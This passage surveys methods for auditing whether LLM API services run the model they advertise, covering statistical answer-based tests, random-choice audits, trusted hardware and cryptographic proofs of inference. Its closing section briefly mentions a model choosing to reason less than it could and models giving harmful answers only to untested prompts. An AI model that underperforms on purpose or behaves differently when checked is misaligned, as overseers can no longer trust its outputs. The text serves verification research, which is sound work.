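A permutation test estimates how large a distance chance alone could produce. The auditor pools the answers, splits them randomly into two new groups, and recalculates the distance. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffles that produced a distance at least as large as the observed one. Auditors who can draw plenty of answers from the trusted copy can instead compare many pairs of samples from it, as Gao and colleagues did in their main experiments.

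Tests of the method on five open models used 50-token continuations of random passages from Wikipedia. With about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts, the median power was 77.4% against quantised models and models with a watermark, a statistical mark that identifies machine-written text. Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. The method detected most swaps between different models every time, but it detected swaps within the Llama family only about three times in four.

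In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 services through which nine companies offered four Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven of the services gave answers that differed significantly from those of the weights Meta had released. A 5% false positive rate would produce one or two such results by chance, and eleven would be extremely unlikely. Some services' answers differed more from those of Meta's model than an entirely different model's answers would have.

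The guarantee covers only the prompts that the auditor sends. If the service and the trusted copy behave the same on 25 passages from Wikipedia, the null hypothesis is true, whatever the service does with other requests. The Hamming kernel can also miss differences, because two different distributions can have a distance of zero.

When a provider is not trying to hide anything, a few prompts can still be informative about the whole model. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model further on computer code, then tested it on the Wikipedia passages, which have little to do with code. The test detected the change more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples.

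### Services that mix models

A provider may send only some requests to the cheaper model. The kernel in effect turns each answer into a list of numbers, and MMD² is the squared distance between the two sources' averages. If a share w of the service's answers comes from the cheaper model, the service's average moves only a fraction w of the way towards the cheaper model's average, so MMD² falls to w² times the value it would have if every answer came from the cheaper model. With a 20% share, MMD² is 4% of that value.

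Cai and colleagues measured the loss of power with two 70-billion-parameter Llama models and their 8-bit versions. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the test flagged the service only about 5% of the time, as often as it would flag an honest one. Their paper uses p for the share of genuine answers in its general description but for the share of 8-bit answers in this experiment, so a reader could easily misread the result as applying to 80% substitution.

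Chance variation in the estimate of MMD² shrinks in proportion to the number of answers, so an auditor needs about 25 times as many answers to detect 20% substitution as to detect full substitution. At Gao and colleagues' prices, the larger audit would still cost less than $25.

Cai and colleagues also found that the test can fail even when every answer comes from a quantised version. For smaller models, its power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%. A test can have a median power of 77.4% across many kinds of change and still have very low power for some of them.

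If a provider can recognise the auditor's prompts and treat them differently from ordinary requests, no number of answers to those prompts will show what its customers receive.

### Asking each ordinary prompt once

Repeating the same 25 prompts ten times does not look like normal use. The rank-based uniformity test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sends each prompt to the service only once. The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

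For each prompt, the auditor also collects 100 answers from a local copy of the advertised model. The auditor then scores every answer, including the service's, by how unusual it is for that model. At each position, the model ranks all possible next tokens by probability, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens. The auditor then finds the percentile of the service's score among the 100 local scores. For example, if it is higher than 83 of them, its percentile is 0.83.

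When the service runs the advertised model, these percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A substitute that tends to choose less expected words will produce too many percentiles near 1. To measure the unevenness, the auditor sorts the n percentiles from smallest to largest, r₁ to rₙ, and calculates the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)².

The fractions (2i − 1)/(2n) are evenly spaced, so the sum is large when the percentiles bunch together.

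Zhu and colleagues compared this test with the MMD test, giving each test 100 requests to the service. They varied the share of answers from the substitute between 0% and 100% and averaged each test's power over all shares. For 4-bit versions of three small models, the new test averaged 39%, 59% and 64%, compared with 21%, 50% and 63% for MMD. Neither test detected 8-bit versions well, with averages of 5% to 13% for the new test and 4% to 16% for MMD. Both did much better when the service had secretly added instructions meant to disable the model's safeguards, with averages of 86% to 90% for the new test and 75% to 82% for MMD.

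The new test's average power also depended on the type of prompt. Against the 4-bit version of Gemma, it fell from 39% to 14% on programming questions.

Another advantage of asking 100 prompts once instead of ten prompts ten times is that the 100 can be drawn at random from ordinary requests. The result can then support a conclusion about ordinary requests, not just about a short list. This works only if the provider can't tell the audit apart from normal traffic. Zhu and colleagues have not tested their method against a provider that knows exactly how it works. The auditor also needs a copy of the model that can score answers, which limits the test to models with downloadable weights.

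### Audits that ask for random choices

Other recent audits need only text from a trusted service, so they also work for closed models. They rely on language models being bad at making random choices. When asked for a random number, a model gives some numbers more often than others, and these numbers differ from one model to another.

Zhang and colleagues' audit, IRIS, prompts the service for short random strings, such as a few digits or a series of coin tosses. A classifier trained on labelled answers from the advertised model and its likely substitutes then looks for "tells", answers that the advertised model would rarely give. The chance of seeing at least one tell follows the formula for rare failures. If the substitute handles 20% of the requests and half of its answers are tells, 29 requests give a 95% chance of at least one. Halving the substitute's share roughly doubles the number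 of requests needed, but would quadruple it for the MMD test. This advantage depends on how rare tells are in the advertised model's own answers. For a single tell in 29 requests to count as evidence at the 5% level, the advertised model must produce one in fewer than about 1 in 560 answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested 17 commercial and open models, which give 272 pairs of an advertised model and a substitute. For each pair, they built a mixed service from real answers, 30% of them from the substitute. With 80 requests, the audit had a detection rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 1.7%. The 85% excludes 54 pairs whose answers were too similar, and many of these pairs were closely related models. If the audit detected none of those, its average detection rate over all pairs would be 68%. When the labelled examples didn't include the substitute, the detection rate was 78% instead of 85%.

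The auditor can easily produce new questions by varying the length of the string and the range of symbols, but the questions still don't look like most customers' requests. Zhang and colleagues call their questions reusable because the same ones work for many services.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use only five fixed questions. A relay passes customers' requests on to models run by others. Each question asks the model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. The auditor asks each question 50 times and compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers from a trusted service, usually the developer's own.

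A chi-squared test gives a p-value for each question, and the auditor combines the five p-values into

T = (1/5) · Σ tan(π·(1/2 − pⱼ)).

The tangent grows quickly as pⱼ approaches zero, so one revealing question can outweigh four uninformative ones. If one p-value is 0.001 and the other four are 0.5, T is about 64 and the combined p-value is 0.005. Averaging the p-values would give 0.4.

Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ordered pairs of 16 current models, with 1,000 audits per pair. The combined p-value averaged about 0.005 for the hardest pair and was lower for all the others. In a closer test of four advertised models, the audit decisions were correct more than 99.5% of the time. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048. The stored answers, which can be reused for many audits, cost at most $0.96 per model.

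These results are not directly comparable with the 77.4% power that Gao and colleagues report. Each of the 240 pairs consists of two different models, and telling a model from its own quantised copy is harder.

Five published questions are also an extreme case of a list that providers know in advance. Miao and colleagues leave the problem of relays that recognise the questions to future work. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that extra training can let a weaker model pass as a stronger one in such audits. Fixed questions therefore protect best against providers who don't expect an audit or don't care about it.

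### Alarms when the model has not changed

All of these audits can wrongly flag a service that runs the right model. Changing the graphics card alone slightly affects the answers. When Zhu and colleagues compared the same model on two types of Nvidia card, their test reported a difference in 6% to 9% of trials and the MMD test in 8% to 14%, instead of the intended 5%.

Formatting can have a much larger effect. The MMD test flagged one company's version of Mistral 7B in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test flagged it in 21% of trials.

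Miao and colleagues tested 26 configuration changes while keeping the model the same, so any alarm was false. Small changes, such as a neutral instruction before the question or a shorter limit on the answer, caused false alarms in at most 31% of audits of Claude Sonnet 5.5, but some of them caused frequent false alarms for the other three models. Changes that affected the style or format of the answer made DeepSeek Flash fail at least 99% of audits. Large changes, such as giving the model a persona, made GPT-6 Sol fail every audit.

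Zhang and colleagues' method is less sensitive to temperature changes. Its average estimate of the substituted share was 4% when only the temperature changed and 53% when the model changed.

| Audit | Requests to the service | Detection power | Alarms with the model unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | about 250 | median of 77% for quantised or watermarked models | 8–14% after a change of graphics card |
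| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | 39–64% for 4-bit versions and 5–13% for 8-bit versions, averaged over all mixing shares | 6–9% after a change of graphics card |
| Zhang and colleagues | 80 | 85% when another model gives 30% of the answers, for four fifths of the pairs | 1.7% on the same service |
| Miao and colleagues | 250 | over 99.5% correct decisions when another model gives all the answers | 0–100%, depending on the change |

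What counts as a false alarm depends on what the provider promised. Zhang and colleagues compared companies offering the same open model and could tell the companies apart in 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to quantisation and differences in low-level software. A customer who paid for the original precision can fairly complain about quantisation, but hardly about different low-level software. The audit shows only that the answers differ, so it can justify asking the provider for an explanation but can't establish fraud by itself.

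Some services return log probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each token was. Cai and colleagues consider these a much stronger signal than text. But log probabilities also vary with hardware and software, and 4 of the 11 services in a March 2025 survey did not provide them.

All these audits assume that the provider treats the auditor's requests like everyone else's. Zhang and colleagues and Miao and colleagues also assume, when they estimate how much of the traffic goes to a substitute, that the provider picks those requests at random and at a constant rate. Each audit also needs a source of answers that the auditor trusts. This is a reasonable requirement when auditing a reseller of someone else's model. But if a developer quietly replaces a closed model on its own official service, there is no independent copy to compare it with. An auditor could then only look for a change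 over time, as Richter and colleagues' sequential test does when the original model remains available.

### The case for verifying the computation

The alternative is to verify the computation that produced an answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) argues that judging a model from its output alone is unreliable, even if the output is good. An audit based on answers uses a few hundred requests to draw a conclusion about millions of others, whereas a proof of the computation can accompany the answer a customer receives. Verifying that answer then doesn't depend on which prompts an auditor chose, whether the provider recognised them, or how many requests went to another model.

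The way to verify which model a service runs with the lowest overhead is to use trusted hardware. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that outsiders, including the machine's owner, cannot read or change. The chip signs a statement of which software and weights it has loaded, and customers check the signature. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with Llama 3 8B on a single Nvidia H100 card. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by 2.9%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, and the wait for the first token rose by 16%, from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With one request at a time, throughput fell by 15% and the wait rose by 9%.

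That figure came from a small model on one card. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites another study that put the overhead at about 20% on the same type of card. Either figure is modest for a check on every answer.

Another drawback of trusted hardware is that customers must trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that this includes trusting the manufacturer's keys, built-in software and protection against attacks that read secrets from physical signals. The method also requires particular Nvidia cards, so it doesn't cover services on Google's or Amazon's own chips. A signed statement helps only if customers know which software and weights to expect, so Cai and colleagues call for open-source software and a way to publish or check the fingerprints of the weights.

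### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A provider can use the commitments and zero-knowledge proofs described earlier to show which model produced an answer, without asking customers to trust a chip. In 2024, Tobin South and colleagues proposed that providers use such proofs to show that a model with secret weights had achieved its published evaluation score. According to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, systems from that period could handle language models of up to 13 billion parameters and took up to 15 minutes per answer.

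Two systems from November 2026 show the field's progress. The table uses Solberg's figures, except for FlashProve's extra computing time, which comes from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

| | FlashProve (Anthropic) | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model proved | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
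| Time compared with ordinary inference | 70–95 times | 41–50 times |
| Speed on one graphics card | about 111 tokens per second | about 44 tokens per second |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of a proof | 18.8 MB | about 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Hides the weights | yes | no |
| What a proof covers | one token by default | the whole answer |

The ratios in the second row use different baselines, so they do not show that Sable is more efficient. In Solberg's own comparison, FlashProve takes about as long per active parameter and token as Sable does for an ordinary model, and much less time than Sable does for a model like Llama 4 Maverick. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents at public prices, which is affordable for an occasional audit but expensive for every message in a chat.

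Each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the model's weights. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to reveal a closed model's weights, so the current system is meant for open models.

Sable and FlashProve also have to replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because a proof needs a calculation with exactly one right result. In normal inference, rounding depends on the hardware and on how many requests the machine handles at once, so the same input can give different outputs. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original on the most likely next token in 86.3% of positions. For two newer Qwen models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on MMLU and GSM8K.

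The proof applies to the answers customers get only if the provider serves this altered version. Song considers this a more basic objection than the cost, and proposes committing to the model as it actually runs. After each answer, the provider proves that randomly selected steps stayed within normal rounding error. In calibration tests on five models, the check rejected none of about 3.8 million honest calculations.

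Checking only a selection weakens the guarantee. With the default 315 samples per answer, Song's proof rules out an answer in which at least half of the computation, or half of the tokens, is wrong. Lowering that threshold to 10% takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much work for the proof. The complete system has so far run only on small models, and took 450 seconds for an answer from a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

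### Requesting proofs after the answers

Guo and colleagues' system, IMMACULATE, reduces the work by requiring proofs for only a few answers. The provider commits to its full-precision model at the start. With every answer, it also commits to a short log of the model's internal scores for the possible next tokens. The auditor sends requests like any other customer, and asks for a proof only after the answer and the commitment have arrived. This is similar to drawing prompts after the model is final, because the provider has to fix its answers before it learns which ones the auditor will check.

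The proof shows how far the logged scores are from those of the full-precision model, and doesn't require every number to match exactly. The distance exceeded a chosen limit at 0.017% of the steps for Llama 3 70B at its normal 16-bit precision, 1.7% for an 8-bit version, and 11% for the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

Individual answers are short, so the test misses many altered ones. In the experiments, it flagged 1.3% to 10.3% of answers from 8-bit versions and 42% to 99% of answers from smaller models. An auditor can still detect cheating at the low rates by checking many answers. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test flags 1% of the altered answers, about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of at least one flag, by the same formula as for rare failures. If the test flags 42% of them, the lowest rate for a smaller model, about 70 checks are enough. The number of checks does not depend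 on how many requests the service handles, so checking adds little work per answer when a provider serves billions of them. Keeping the logs slowed the service by at most 1%. A proof took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference, but the provider would need one for fewer than 1 in 100,000 requests.

Guo and colleagues estimate that the test falsely flags fewer than 1 in 100,000 answers. They extrapolated this figure from the most extreme values they observed, because they had only a few thousand honest answers and the test flagged none of them. To protect honest providers, they suggest checking 3,000 answers a day and raising an alarm only if the test flags four or more. If the test flags 0.1% of all answers from a dishonest provider, the auditor would catch the provider on about 35% of days and almost certainly within a month.

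The experiments have two limitations. Guo and colleagues present the system as an alternative to trusted hardware, but their prototype uses a trusted processor for the checking instead of a cryptographic proof. A zero-knowledge version would remove the need for that processor but might require far more computation per check. They also assume that the provider cannot distinguish the auditor's requests from those of other customers, an assumption that audits based on answers also depend on. It would matter less if ordinary customers could demand proofs for a random sample of the answers they had already received, because their requests are the real traffic.

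### What a proof of identity leaves open

A proof of inference lets customers check that their answers come from the model that passed an audit. It does not show that the model does as well on other prompts as on the tested ones. Luck and colleagues' certified models failed on fresh data, although none of the proofs was false.

A valid proof also doesn't show that an answer is safe. If a committed model gives harmful answers to rare requests that no auditor tried, each of those answers can come with a valid proof. Among other things, Song also excludes from the guarantee whether information from outside tools is true and whether the model chooses to reason less than it could.
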